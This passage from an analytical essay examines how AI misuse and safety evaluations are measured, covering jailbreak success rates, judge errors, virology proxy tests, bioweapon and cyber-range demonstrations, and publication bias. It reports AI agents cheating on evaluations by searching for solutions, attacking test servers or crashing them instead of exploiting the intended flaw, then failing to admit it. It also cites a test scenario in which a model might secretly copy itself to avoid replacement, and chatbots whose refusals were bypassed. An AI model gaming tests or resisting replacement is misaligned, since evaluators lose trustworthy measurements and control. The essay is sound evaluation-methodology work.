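The 64 percent is the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts when each has a 2 percent chance of succeeding (1 − 0.98⁵⁰ = 0.64), calculated as in the earlier example of an attacker with 5 or 100 attempts. With the 392 attempts in Huang's study, even a 1 percent chance per attempt gives a 98 percent chance of at least one success.

To test the effect of repetition alone, Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unaltered requests to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each. For 83 percent of the requests, at least one reply counted as harmful. In an earlier study by Chu and colleagues, the best of 17 specialised attack methods scored 88 percent on that model, and most scored below 60. The two teams used different judges, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but they are a good reason to doubt that an attack's ingenuity explains its pooled score.

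The calculation behind the 64 percent assumes that every request is equally likely to succeed. Suppose instead that 2 of the 100 requests always work and the other 98 never do. The rate per attempt is still 2 percent, but the pooled rate is now also 2 percent, however often the testers repeat themselves. A pooled rate therefore depends partly on how evenly the successes are spread, and this can reverse a comparison between models:

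| | Rate per attempt | Pooled over 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Model A: every request works 2% of the time | 2% | 64% |
| Model B: 10 requests in 100 always work, the rest never do | 10% | 10% |

Which model is more dangerous depends on whether the attacker can tell when an attempt works. Someone trying to break into a computer can keep trying and will usually notice a success, so the pooled rate is a reasonable guide. A novice with 50 sets of laboratory instructions, only one of them correct, can't tell which one it is and has a 2 percent chance of picking it at random. Pooling therefore suits cyberattacks better than biology, unless the attacker can check the answers.

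Testers could avoid most of the confusion over success rates by publishing the result of every attempt on every request, so readers could calculate whichever rate they need. Chouldechova and colleagues found that many studies don't define their success rate clearly, and had to run new experiments because the existing records weren't detailed enough.

### Harmless requests and mistaken judges

A coherent comparison can still lack measurement validity, for example if the "harmful" requests aren't harmful. Chu and colleagues wrote their 160 requests to violate AI companies' usage policies. Without any attack, the requests succeeded 31 to 52 percent of the time, depending on the model, and as much as 94 percent in some categories. Chouldechova and colleagues found that one request only asked how creators of adult content manage their online presence. They judged that answering would clearly break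 OpenAI's policy for one of the ten requests about political activities, would be borderline for seven, and would be clearly acceptable for two. Answering those two would still have made a model look less safe.

There is no standard definition of harm to settle such cases. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compares four widely used collections of test prompts. One defines harm by which of two replies people preferred. Another defines it as a violation of the model's own safety constraints, so the same reply could be harmful from a strict model and acceptable from a lenient one. A precise definition isn't enough, because testers could measure it perfectly and still not be measuring harm. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of defining a harmful reply as one containing the word "hibiscus".

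Even with good requests and a sensible definition, the judge makes mistakes. Let a be the true share of harmful replies, t the share of harmful replies that the judge catches, and f the share of harmless replies that the judge wrongly flags. Then, on average:

measured rate = (t × a) + (f × (1 − a))

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two models that each produce harmful replies 50 percent of the time. The judge is right about 80 percent of the replies from each, yet the measured rates are 46 and 60 percent. These rates would result if the judge caught 76 percent of harmful replies and wrongly flagged 16 percent of harmless ones for the first model, and 90 and 30 percent for the second. Errors also differed between models in one study of two automated judges, which often mistook a particular safe behaviour of Anthropic's Claude 2.1 for a harmful one but rarely made that mistake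 with other models.

False alarms matter most when harm is rare, as it usually is in tests of well-protected models. If the judge in the opening example catches every harmful reply but also flags 1 percent of harmless ones, about half of its 100 flagged replies are mistakes. A model that never gave a harmful reply would still have about 50 replies flagged, and with 50 attempts per request, its pooled success rate would be about 40 percent.

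Testers who have checked a sample of the judge's decisions by hand can correct for these errors:

estimated true rate = (measured rate − f) / (t − f)

When the measured rate is low, a small change in f can greatly change the corrected estimate. If the measured rate is 2 percent and t is 100 percent, the estimate is about 1 percent when f is 1 percent, but about 0.5 percent when f is 1.5 percent. Testers also need separate values of t and f for each model, which Chouldechova and colleagues say studies rarely assess.

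### Experts as judges

Testers usually check automated judges against human experts, but experts disagree too, and the usual way of reporting agreement can hide this. Suppose two experts read 100 replies, each marks 5 as harmful, and they choose completely different ones. They still agree on the other 90. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

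expected agreement = (0.95 × 0.95) + (0.05 × 0.05) = 0.905

kappa = (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = −0.05

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so these experts agreed slightly less often than expected by chance, even though they agreed 90 percent of the time. Kappa should also be calculated from scores the experts gave before talking to each other. RAND's adjudicators submitted their final scores after a group discussion, which may have improved the scores but made them less independent.

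Experts can also agree and be wrong, because incorrect biology can be hard to spot on paper. Joe Torres, a senior author of the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, says the models often gave answers that "looked plausible but were wrong", according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The same article describes tests in which biologists with doctorates wrote protocols faster and better with Anthropic's models than with the internet alone, but every protocol contained critical errors that would have made the experiment fail. Reducing ten fatal errors to two raises a protocol's score on a quality scale, but the experiment will still fail unless the user can find and fix the remaining two.

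Novices are poor judges of whether their own answers are correct. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, participants with AI who said they were 100 percent confident were right only about 45 percent of the time. The AI group's answers were also about 38 words longer than the control group's and more often written as step-by-step lists. Zhang and colleagues mostly had answer keys, but a judge grading free-form plans could easily mistake this style for competence.

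An accurate reply may still add little if the information is already public. A reply copied from a textbook and one that solves a problem no textbook covers could both be labelled "harmful". RAND's narrower use of the word distinguishes them, but only as a yes-or-no judgement. A better scoring sheet would record whether a reply is correct and, separately, how long a person with a search engine would take to find the same information.

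### A virology test as a stand-in for the laboratory

Biology testers use quizzes and harmless tasks as proxies, which are easier tasks whose results they expect to track what they want to measure. One of the most influential is the 322-question Virology Capabilities Test, developed by the non-profit SecureBio and others. It asks about laboratory methods and how to diagnose and fix failed experiments. Hindustan Times reported in May 2026 that about three dozen leading experts averaged 22 percent on portions of the test, while the latest models scored 55 to 61 percent. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, novices with only the internet scored about 5 percent, while those with AI scored about 28 percent, higher than the experts' average.

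Each question lists between 4 and 10 statements, and an answer counts only if it identifies all the true ones and no false ones. This rule widens differences in knowledge. If a question has five statements and the chance of judging each correctly is independent, someone who is right about 74 percent of statements gets 22 percent of questions right (0.74⁵), while someone who is right about 90 percent gets 59 percent (0.9⁵). A 16-point gap in knowledge becomes a 37-point gap in the score. Novices with AI also did better when Zhang and colleagues gave partial credit, so the rule doesn't fully explain their advantage.

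Experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except colleagues and language models. Excluding colleagues matters because a virologist with a failed experiment would often ask one.

Small differences between models' scores mean little. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives Beam 52 percent on a text-only version of the test, tied for third among 13 models, compared with 21.1 percent for experts. The text-only version has 101 questions, according to the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), so the margin of error around 52 percent is about 10 points in either direction.

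A high score on this test is good evidence that a model can troubleshoot a well-described experiment, but much weaker evidence that a novice using it will succeed in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues chose their models partly for their scores on this test and still found no significant effect on laboratory success. They point out that people often treat the scores as predictions of how useful a model is to novices, even though experts wrote the questions in technical language. The test also leaves out physical skills, such as keeping cells free of contamination.

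The trial doesn't show that the test is useless either, because its estimate was too imprecise to exclude a large benefit and the models that score 55 to 61 percent are newer than the ones its participants used. Since participants switched freely between models, the trial provides roughly one data point on how well the test predicts laboratory success. Researchers could find out by running comparable trials with several models that have different scores.

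The choice of proxy can also determine whether a model appears to outperform people. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that every model OpenAI tested beat the average human score of 40 percent on another set of virology questions from SecureBio. But when OpenAI asked models to explain in their own words how to fix faulty laboratory protocols, every model scored below the median expert's 42 percent. A company could truthfully support either conclusion by publishing only one of these results.

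When a model refuses some questions, testing the product and testing what the model knows can give different scores. If a model refuses 30 of 100 questions and answers 42 of the other 70 correctly, its accuracy is 42 percent overall and 60 percent on the questions it answered. The *Beam Model Technical Report* recommends reading both accuracy figures alongside the refusal rate.

### Describing an action and taking it

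Many safety tests describe a situation to a model and ask what it would do or which action is right. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that the answers are poor evidence about agents. An agent is a language model inside a scaffold, software that gives it tools and memory and feeds the results of its actions back to it.

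In one example, a tester tells a model that its developer will replace it tomorrow with a version that has had more safety training. The tester adds that the model could secretly copy itself to avoid this, and asks whether it would. An agent in the same position would instead get messages about lunch, a fire-safety policy and a cheerful email about the upgrade, and would have to work out from these that it had an opportunity to copy itself.

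To get from the model's answer to the agent's behaviour, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young say, a tester has to make two assumptions. One is that the answer carries over to a model in a scaffold, and the other is that behaviour carries over from one real situation to others. They concentrate on the first assumption and give four reasons to doubt it:

- **Inputs:** A questionnaire states the relevant facts briefly, while an agent has to find them in a mass of other material.
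- **Outputs:** A questionnaire usually offers a few ready-made choices, while an agent builds its own plan from many small actions, each of which may look harmless.
- **Interaction:** A questionnaire usually ends after one reply, while an agent sees what its actions do and adjusts.
- **Internal processing:** A scaffold prompts the model to plan and lets it use stored information, which can change its decisions.

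In some studies, agents often carried out harmful requests that the same models usually refused in conversation. Of the evidence cited here, these studies are the most relevant to misuse. Other research shows that trivial changes in wording can alter a model's answers, and in one experiment a scaffold raised success on a number puzzle from about 7 percent to 74 percent. The puzzle result is less relevant because it concerns what the system can do, not whether it would do something harmful.

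Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concede that their case is preliminary and the question is still open. I think they have shown that reassuring questionnaire answers don't justify trusting an agent. They haven't shown that the answers are worthless, since models that give worse answers might also tend to behave worse. Psychologists check an extraversion questionnaire by seeing whether people with high scores behave like extraverts. AI researchers could do the same by giving many models both the questionnaire and a realistic simulated task, then comparing how the models rank on each.

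### When an agent cheats on the test

Cyber ranges avoid this problem because the agent has to act. The usual task is to find a "flag", a string of characters hidden in a simulated system, and a program checks whether the agent submitted the right one. The check is objective, but it doesn't show how the agent got the flag.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. It defines cheating as going outside a task's scope or breaking its rules to reach the goal by a shortcut, such as searching the internet for the solution or attacking the computer that runs the test. All five models tested sometimes tried to cheat, though nobody had prompted them to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates ranging from 7.8 percent of runs for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to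 14.1 percent (67 of 475) for OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

These are rates of attempted cheating, and AISI calls them lower bounds because the language model it used to find cheating may have missed some. When asked, the models didn't reliably admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was also a poor guide, and The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning in 87 percent of its cheating cases. AISI says its staff review transcripts by hand before publishing a capability score and that, to its knowledge, no undetected cheating has inflated its results. This is reassuring about the published scores, although the reviewers could still miss cheating they don't recognise.

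Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, looked for successful cheating in past tests by CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Such cheating accounted for at least 0.3 percent of runs on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, and at least 4.8 percent on CAISI's own version of CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known software flaws. In some of the CVE-Bench cases, the agent was supposed to disable a server through a particular flaw but overwhelmed it with data instead. The automatic scorer recorded a success because the server had stopped responding.

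An agent may take a test server offline without exploiting the intended flaw. Whether that should count as a success depends on the claim being tested. It is no evidence that the agent can exploit the flaw, but a real server would still be offline. Copying a published solution is different, because an attacker who targets an undiscovered flaw has no published solution to copy. Testers should therefore report these cases separately instead of deleting them.

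How testers treat cheating can largely determine the result. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
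| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR's standard practice is to count cheating as failure, but this may understate what the model could have done legitimately. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It still concluded, based on the long-term trend and other test scores from OpenAI, that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing systems in software and research tasks.

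### Ranking and warning with imperfect scores

A score can be wrong and still put models in the right order. The formula for judge error can be rewritten as:

measured rate = f + (t − f) × a

If t and f are the same for two models, and t is larger than f, the model with the higher true rate will also have the higher measured rate on average, even if the judge exaggerates both rates. Equal values of t and f are most plausible for successive versions of one model, which tend to write in similar ways, and less plausible for models from rival companies. To compare models fairly, testers also have to use the same requests and pool attempts in the same way. Even then, models A and B in the earlier table change places when the number of attempts changes.

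Scores can also serve as warnings. Hindustan Times reports that results on the Virology Capabilities Test influenced developers' recent decisions to add safeguards. Using a proxy this way is sensible, even if the proxy may exaggerate how much help novices get, because a missed danger could do far more harm than a false alarm.

A score at the level of human experts is less useful as a warning sign when nearly every model reaches it. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* describes a model that roughly matched the human experts on the virology test but did no better than other open models. If ordinary models reach that level, a developer can no longer use it to decide which ones need closer study, and has to turn to harder questions or laboratory trials.

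## What one successful misuse shows

If a company claims that its chatbot can't help anyone break into a particular computer system, one success proves the company wrong, even after a thousand refusals. The tester needs neither a success rate nor a control group, so claims that a misuse is possible are the easiest kind to support. But the tester has to be sure that the success was real, and even a real one shows very little about how often it would happen again, how the attacker would have done without the chatbot, or what would happen with a different target.

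### When a success is real

Statisticians express the strength of evidence as a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a result is under one hypothesis than under another. Here the hypotheses are that a model can produce a certain harmful output and that it can't. For a success that testers have reproduced, Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the ratio as:

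likelihood ratio = 1/ε

The false-positive probability, ε, is the chance that the testers would report a success with a model that can't produce the output. If ε is 1 percent, the likelihood ratio is 100. Someone who thought there was a 20 percent chance that the model was capable (odds of 1 to 4) should now put the odds at 25 to 1, or about 96 percent.

This formula assumes that the testers always find the output if the model can produce it. If they find it only with probability s, the ratio is s/ε, because the more real successes testers miss, the more likely it is that a reported one is a mistake. With s at 10 percent and ε at 1 percent, the ratio falls to 10 and the 96 percent falls to about 71 percent.

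A false positive can occur when a judge mistakes plausible nonsense for working instructions, when an expert puts the hard part of the answer into the question and then credits the model with it, or when an agent copies a published solution to a hacking task. Repeating the test removes only the mistakes that vary from one attempt to the next. If two judges are each wrong 10 percent of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong 1 percent of the time, so ε is 1 percent and the ratio is 100. If they share the same misconception, ε stays at 10 percent and the ratio at 10.

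The value of ε also depends on the exact claim. A tester is unlikely to be wrong that a model produced a text that alarmed a biologist, because the tester can reread the text and ask the biologist. A claim that the instructions in the text would work could easily be wrong, and nobody can check it by trying to make a biological weapon.

### Why it gives no rate

One success in one attempt is compatible with almost any success rate. The exact 95 percent interval runs from 2.5 to 100 percent, and it assumes that the tester planned to make only one attempt. Many testers keep going until something works, so their last attempt is a success however rare successes are, and readers need to know how many attempts failed.

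Knowing this can reverse the apparent meaning of a success. Suppose testers send a model 520 harmful requests, the number in a widely used set called AdvBench, and get one harmful reply. They want to know whether the model's rate of harmful replies is 1 percent or 0.5 percent. They would expect about five harmful replies at the higher rate and between two and three at the lower one, so a single harmful reply is nearly seven times more probable at the lower rate. That reply proves that the model can misbehave, but it is also evidence that the model has the lower rate. Kaur warns against comparing this sort of likelihood ratio with 1/ε, because the two address different questions.

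Testers also have to count independent trials. An expert who sends a hundred messages, adapting each to the previous reply, has run one trial in Kaur's terms, because the messages aren't independent. A second trial requires a different person or a fresh session. By this standard, the best-known demonstrations of misuse consist of very few trials.

### The MIT classroom exercise

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes a one-hour exercise in a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Three groups of three or four students and instructors, none with graduate-level scientific training, asked chatbots to guide them through conceiving, designing and acquiring something likely to cause a pandemic. The groups used GPT-4, with a limit of 25 questions, and several other chatbots.

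Within an hour, the chatbots had suggested four viruses, outlined how scientists obtain them and pointed to published laboratory methods. Soice and colleagues concluded that chatbots would make pandemic agents widely accessible as soon as scientists credibly identified them, even to people with little or no laboratory training. They expected the number of people able to kill tens of millions to increase dramatically.

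The exercise had no comparison group with an hour and a search engine but no chatbots. The participating groups could also use search engines on their own devices, so nobody can tell how much of their progress came from the chatbots. They had also heard experts discuss biological risks earlier in the course, which may have helped them decide what to ask. A comparison with people who had not taken the course would have tested this.

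Soice and colleagues acknowledge that the work was a qualitative classroom exercise, without repeated prompts or detailed records, and that they based the paper on what the groups reported at the end. They also say that chatbots could not yet guide non-experts through reliably causing a pandemic. They attribute this mainly to how little the public knows about suitable viruses, rather than to the chatbots' limitations. But nobody in the class attempted laboratory work, so the exercise provides no evidence about whether the chatbots' help would have been good enough. In one case the chatbots left out an essential requirement, which the researchers noticed but a beginner might have missed.

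The exercise does show that the refusal training of some chatbots in 2023 could fail within an hour against people with no scientific training. Two groups got round occasional refusals with techniques they had found online, and the third encountered no refusals. This finding needs no control group because it concerns how the chatbots behaved, not how much the students gained. Zhang and colleagues later ran a trial with a comparison group and drew a more limited conclusion about novices, that models let more people use biological expertise for tasks done on a computer.

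Kevin Esvelt, the MIT genetic engineer who conceived the exercise, took another demonstration to the White House the same year. According to La Nación's *Bots de IA le explicaron a científicos cómo fabricar armas biológicas*, he asked ChatGPT for help assembling a deadly pathogen, and it gave accurate instructions that included what to buy. He brought test tubes of the unassembled components to a meeting. This showed officials that someone could obtain the materials, which a transcript alone could not have shown. But Esvelt already knew how to do this kind of work, so the components did not show whether ChatGPT had given him anything he could not have found in a textbook.

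### Forty thousand predicted poisons

In 2022, Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and two colleagues published *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, which describes a demonstration with software that designs candidate drugs. The software normally penalises molecules that it predicts will be toxic. For a conference organised by a Swiss government laboratory, the team made it reward predicted toxicity instead. In under six hours, it generated 40,000 molecules that scored within the range the researchers wanted. These included the nerve agent VX and other known chemical weapons, along with new molecules that the software predicted would be more toxic. The researchers called the result a computational proof of concept for making biochemical weapons.

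The word "making" overstates the result, because nobody synthesised or tested any of the molecules. This would matter less if most of them were certain to be as toxic as predicted, but a search that keeps only the highest-scoring molecules also keeps some that the scoring model rated too highly. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the software scores a million molecules, of which 10,000 are truly as toxic as the researchers specified. If the scoring model correctly flags 90 percent of those and wrongly flags 3 percent of the rest, its list will contain 9,000 + 29,700 = 38,700 molecules, only 23 percent of which are that toxic.

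The known weapons on the list partly answer this objection. The training data did not include them, so the scoring model must have learned something real about toxicity. But the researchers had steered the search towards molecules like VX, which makes it less surprising that VX turned up. Finding a few known weapons on the list also doesn't show what share of the other molecules are mistakes.

*Security challenges by AI-assisted protein design* (Hunter, 2024) cites Margaret Kosal, a security researcher at Georgia Tech, who says an attacker would still need advanced chemistry skills and suitable materials to make a predicted molecule, and would have to handle it safely. She expects this to be harder for new chemicals, whose properties nobody has studied, than for known ones.

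The demonstration lacks a comparison with what a chemist could already do without this software. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) argues that practically everyone in computational drug design knew that a program for avoiding toxicity could also seek it. He also sees little reason for an attacker to want new nerve agents when the old ones are lethal enough, and points out that a usable weapon needs properties that a toxicity score does not measure. This is a strong argument that this particular use does not greatly increase practical risk, though it depends on the attacker's aims. He concedes that attackers would be interested in an agent that avoided existing controls or detection, but thinks the models of the time did not help with that.

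The existence claim still holds. As the review *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* explains, the demonstration showed how easily someone could redirect a drug-design program and how many candidates the search would produce, but not that any particular candidate was toxic. Specialists may have known this already, but many officials probably did not. Ekins's slides list contact with the White House in March 2022 and a talk in June to the Australia Group, whose member countries coordinate export controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons. He also mentions a call from the FBI and asks whether the work should have been done.

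As others repeated the result, they tended to drop the uncertainty. *The Sarin shortcut* (2025), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, said that more than a few of the molecules would "assuredly" be missing from current control lists and be at least as toxic as VX. *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026), published that September in the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review, had a headline about the shock of 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours. The headline omitted the word "predicted" and referred to biological weapons, although the molecules were chemicals.

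### The experts' transcripts

In April 2026, the *New York Times* reported on more than a dozen conversations in which chatbots had given experts information about biological weapons. La Nación, which published the report in Spanish, says the chatbots described how to buy genetic material, turn it into a weapon and release it in public places. Some also suggested ways to avoid detection. The experts claimed more broadly that AI, along with other recent technologies, had significantly increased the risk of a biological attack by enabling more people to carry one out.

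One of the experts was David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist whom an AI company had hired to test a product before release. He told the *Times*, in remarks SFist reprinted, that the chatbot answered "questions that I hadn't thought to ask it". This makes it less likely that the result was a false positive in which Relman's own questions supplied the plan. He said the company added some safeguards afterwards, though he thought they were insufficient. A confidentiality agreement prevented him from naming the company.

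The companies made several replies, each of which raises a separate question.

- **The conversations lacked the detail needed to cause harm.** OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all said this, and an Anthropic representative distinguished plausible text from instructions that someone could act on. If they are right, the experts counted as successes some conversations that were not. One scientist had asked Google's Deep Research tool for a protocol for making a virus and received 8,000 words. He said they were not completely accurate but could still have helped an attacker significantly. Both he and the companies could be right, since a text can save an attacker months of reading without being enough to follow.
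- **The information was already public.** This is a claim about marginal risk, and the transcripts can't settle it because nobody gave a comparable expert, or a comparable beginner, the same task without a chatbot. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a developer of the Virology Capabilities Test, told Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that typing a question and getting a synthesised answer is very different from searching for the pieces and probably failing. That is plausible, but his "probably" is what a control group would measure.
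- **Newer models would refuse.** A Google spokesperson said this about the more serious requests, including the one for the virus protocol. It would limit how long the finding holds, although La Nación also mentions a recent report that Google's newest model was worse than others at refusing high-risk biology questions, and notes that older models remain available.

Outside experts who read the conversations for the *Times* also disagreed about how much the conversations mattered. Some called the strategies remarkably creative and realistic. The virologist Gustavo Palacios emphasised hands-on skill and, according to La Tercera's *Qué se sabe de los bots de IA*, asked whether an untrained person could take apart and reassemble a Swiss watch. Jens Kuhn, an expert on biological weapons, thinks that turning a virus into a weapon is harder than making one, and that AI could help with the logistics.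 If he is right, the transcripts cover a part of the problem that laboratory trials leave out.

The transcripts are good evidence that several chatbots, including publicly available ones, sometimes gave experts material that other experts considered dangerous. In one conversation ChatGPT refused a request and then helped with it, so its safeguards were inconsistent. The conversations can't show how a beginner would have done. Since the *Times* withheld the dangerous details, outsiders can't check which of the companies' objections apply to which conversation.

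Zhang and colleagues suggest that a plausible but wrong answer might deter misuse better than a refusal, because it sends people down dead ends. If developers adopt this safeguard, this kind of evidence may become less reliable, because testers could record wrong answers as successful attacks, which would raise ε.

### Ten runs on one network

Cyber ranges avoid some of these uncertainties because the attacker has to complete the attack. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) describes a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attack on it has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and the institute estimates that a person would need about 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all the steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps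 on average, compared with 16 for the next-best model. The Decoder reports that a later version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts.

Three completions are more than enough for an existence claim. For a rate, ten attempts leave a lot of uncertainty:

| Version | Completed attacks | Observed rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 3 of 10 | 30% | about 7% to 65% |
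| Later | 6 of 10 | 60% | about 26% to 88% |

The intervals overlap so much that the improvement could be luck. Fisher's exact test gives about a 37 percent chance of a difference at least this large if the two versions were equally good. The better evidence of progress is that the later version also completed AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. The earlier version had failed to finish it.

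More attempts would narrow the intervals, but the results would still apply only to this network, with these instructions and a limit of 100 million tokens. The limit matters because the model was still making progress when it reached it. Results on other networks can also differ. In April, the same version that completed the attack on The Last Ones in 30 percent of attempts never completed the one on Cooling Tower. That failure provides little evidence about the model's ability to attack industrial equipment, because the model got stuck in the ordinary office computing part of the range.

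AISI concludes that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks on its own, once someone has directed it to and given it access. This conclusion is reasonable, but it already generalises from one artificial network to a class of real ones. AISI doesn't extend the claim to well-defended systems. Its ranges had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off security alerts.

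### More runs or more scenarios

Repeating a run and adding a scenario reduce different kinds of uncertainty. Suppose testers could draw J scenarios at random from a large collection and make m runs in each. Each scenario has its own true success rate, and these rates have mean μ and variance B across the collection.

Within a scenario whose true rate is p, a single run either succeeds or fails, so its variance is p(1 − p). W is the average of p(1 − p) over the collection, and it equals μ(1 − μ) − B. The success rate that testers observe in one scenario therefore varies for two reasons: they might have drawn a different scenario (B), and the m runs might have gone differently (W/m). Averaging over J independent scenarios divides both parts by J:

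variance of the overall average = B/J + W/(J × m)

Making more runs per scenario shrinks only the second term. The first term shrinks only if the testers add scenarios.

For example, suppose the average success rate is 30 percent and the true rates have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between scenarios. Then B = 0.2² = 0.04 and W = 0.3 × 0.7 − 0.04 = 0.17. With 100 runs to spend, the testers could choose any of these designs:

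| Design | Variance from scenarios | Variance from runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 scenario, 100 runs | 0.0400 | 0.0017 | 20.4 points |
| 10 scenarios, 10 runs each | 0.0040 | 0.0017 | 7.5 points |
| 100 scenarios, 1 run each | 0.0004 | 0.0017 | 4.6 points |

The single-scenario design is by far the worst for estimating the overall average. Even a million runs would leave a standard error of 20 points. Its users might not notice this if they treated the runs as independent samples from the whole collection. With 30 successes in 100 runs, they would then calculate a standard error of 4.6 points, less than a quarter of the correct figure.

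Kaur expresses the same problem as an effective sample size:

effective sample size = n / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

Here n is the total number of runs and ρ is the correlation between runs in the same scenario, which is B/[μ(1 − μ)], or about 0.19 in the example. One hundred runs in one scenario estimate the overall average about as precisely as 5 independent runs would, and ten runs in each of ten scenarios estimate it about as precisely as 37 would.

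Kaur applies the formula to benchmarks, whose prompts often come from a few templates, and finds a related difficulty in Anthropic's results for Claude 2. Anthropic sampled five replies to each of 328 prompts and reported four prompts with a reply judged more harmful than a standard refusal. That is 1.2 percent of the prompts, but the rate users encounter is the share of replies that are harmful. For one of the four prompts, about half of the sampled replies were judged more harmful than a refusal, so the share of all replies could have been anywhere from about 0.3 to 1.1 percent.

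One run per scenario gives the most precise average, but testers then can't tell variation between scenarios from variation between runs, which is why the change of sign between RAND's vignettes is so hard to interpret. Cost matters too, since building a simulated network takes far more work than running a model on it again. If a new scenario costs C times as much as another run, the most efficient number of runs per scenario is:

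m = √(C × W/B)

With the numbers above and C = 100, this gives about 21 runs.

Testers who have only one scenario can't estimate B. Nobody has a complete list of scenarios to sample from, so designers pick them by hand. The formula is too optimistic for a set chosen this way, because it accounts for chance in sampling but not for a systematic preference for easy networks. A single scenario is still useful for comparing models, because every model is tested on the same network, though the ranking might be different on another one.

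### Which cases people publish

Soice and colleagues published their classroom exercise because they judged the results "concerning enough to warrant publication". Wanting to warn people is understandable, but they might not have published a paper if the students had learned nothing. This selection makes false positives more likely among published cases than among all tests.

Suppose 20 teams test a model that can't produce a certain harmful output, and each has a 5 percent chance of wrongly reporting that it did. The chance that at least one team reports a success is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. If a capable model would certainly have led to a published success too, the published success has a likelihood ratio of only 1/0.64, or about 1.6. Readers who see only that success might think the ratio is 1/0.05 = 20. If another team then tests the published case and commits in advance to reporting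 the outcome, its success is far better evidence than the original report. It does have a ratio of 20, because it wasn't picked out from many attempts.

Selection can also hide the worst cases. Esvelt gave the *Times* some of his conversations but withheld others as too dangerous to share, and Relman's agreement kept a company's name out of the report. Ekins says the Swiss laboratory reviewed his team's paper before submission, and that the journal's editor and reviewers removed details even after the researchers had censored themselves. So published cases may be more alarming than the average test but less alarming than the worst.

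Companies rarely publish the numbers needed to correct for this. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one result that gave exact counts of both harmful outcomes and trials. None gave the information needed to adjust for related prompts. Zhang proposes a register of tested attacker profiles, which could also list how many red-team campaigns succeeded and how many began, the missing denominator, without revealing any dangerous transcripts.

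### When one case is enough

Soice and colleagues argue that the harm from a failure in pandemic biology may be too great to take chances. They calculate that releasing one of the viruses would kill a million people in expectation even if it had only a 5 percent chance of causing a pandemic, which implies about 20 million deaths if it did. It therefore seems unreasonable to wait for a confidence interval before acting.

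Decision theory partly supports them. Let L be the loss from releasing an unsafe model divided by the loss from delaying a safe one. A company that wants to minimise expected losses should delay whenever the odds that the model is unsafe exceed 1/L. If L is 100, it should delay once the probability passes about 1 percent. Suppose the company starts at 0.5 percent and then sees evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10. The probability rises to about 4.8 percent, so the company should delay, even though the model is probably safe.

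But the likelihood ratio has to compare unsafe models with acceptable ones, whereas 1/ε compares models that can produce the output with models that can't. Almost any model might produce one alarming transcript if the tester is skilled enough. Using two of Kaur's illustrative rates, suppose the tester would succeed with 90 percent of unsafe models and 85 percent of acceptable ones. The likelihood ratio of a success is then 0.90/0.85, or about 1.06, which barely raises the probability that the model is unsafe above 0.5 percent. A rule that blocked release after one such success would also block 85 percent of acceptable models.

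The estimate of a million expected deaths also assumes that the virus has been released. The expected harm from a chatbot is that figure multiplied by the chance that someone obtains and releases a virus because of the chatbot, and the classroom exercise did not measure that chance. A huge harm of unknown probability doesn't justify every precaution, but it can justify spending a lot to find out the probability.

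The amount of evidence needed depends on the action it is meant to justify. Repairing a failed safeguard takes a company relatively little effort, so one reproduced transcript is usually sufficient. Soice and colleagues also propose that companies screen all synthetic DNA for dangerous sequences, which would be worth doing even if chatbots gave attackers no help. Their proposal to remove certain biology papers from training data needs more support, because it would make models less useful for research in the affected fields. They estimate that the removal would affect under 1 percent of the articles in PubMed, a large database of biomedical literature, and consider the lost benefits distant. A company gives up far more by withholding an entire model, so it should first find out whether the same tester could have got the same answer from last year's model or a search engine.

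## What a failure to find misuse shows

David Krueger, a professor of machine learning at the University of Montreal, told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests "can show that an AI system is dangerous" but can't show that it is safe. He was talking about superintelligent systems, but Zhang, who devised the attacker taxonomy, quotes him in an argument about misuse of today's models.

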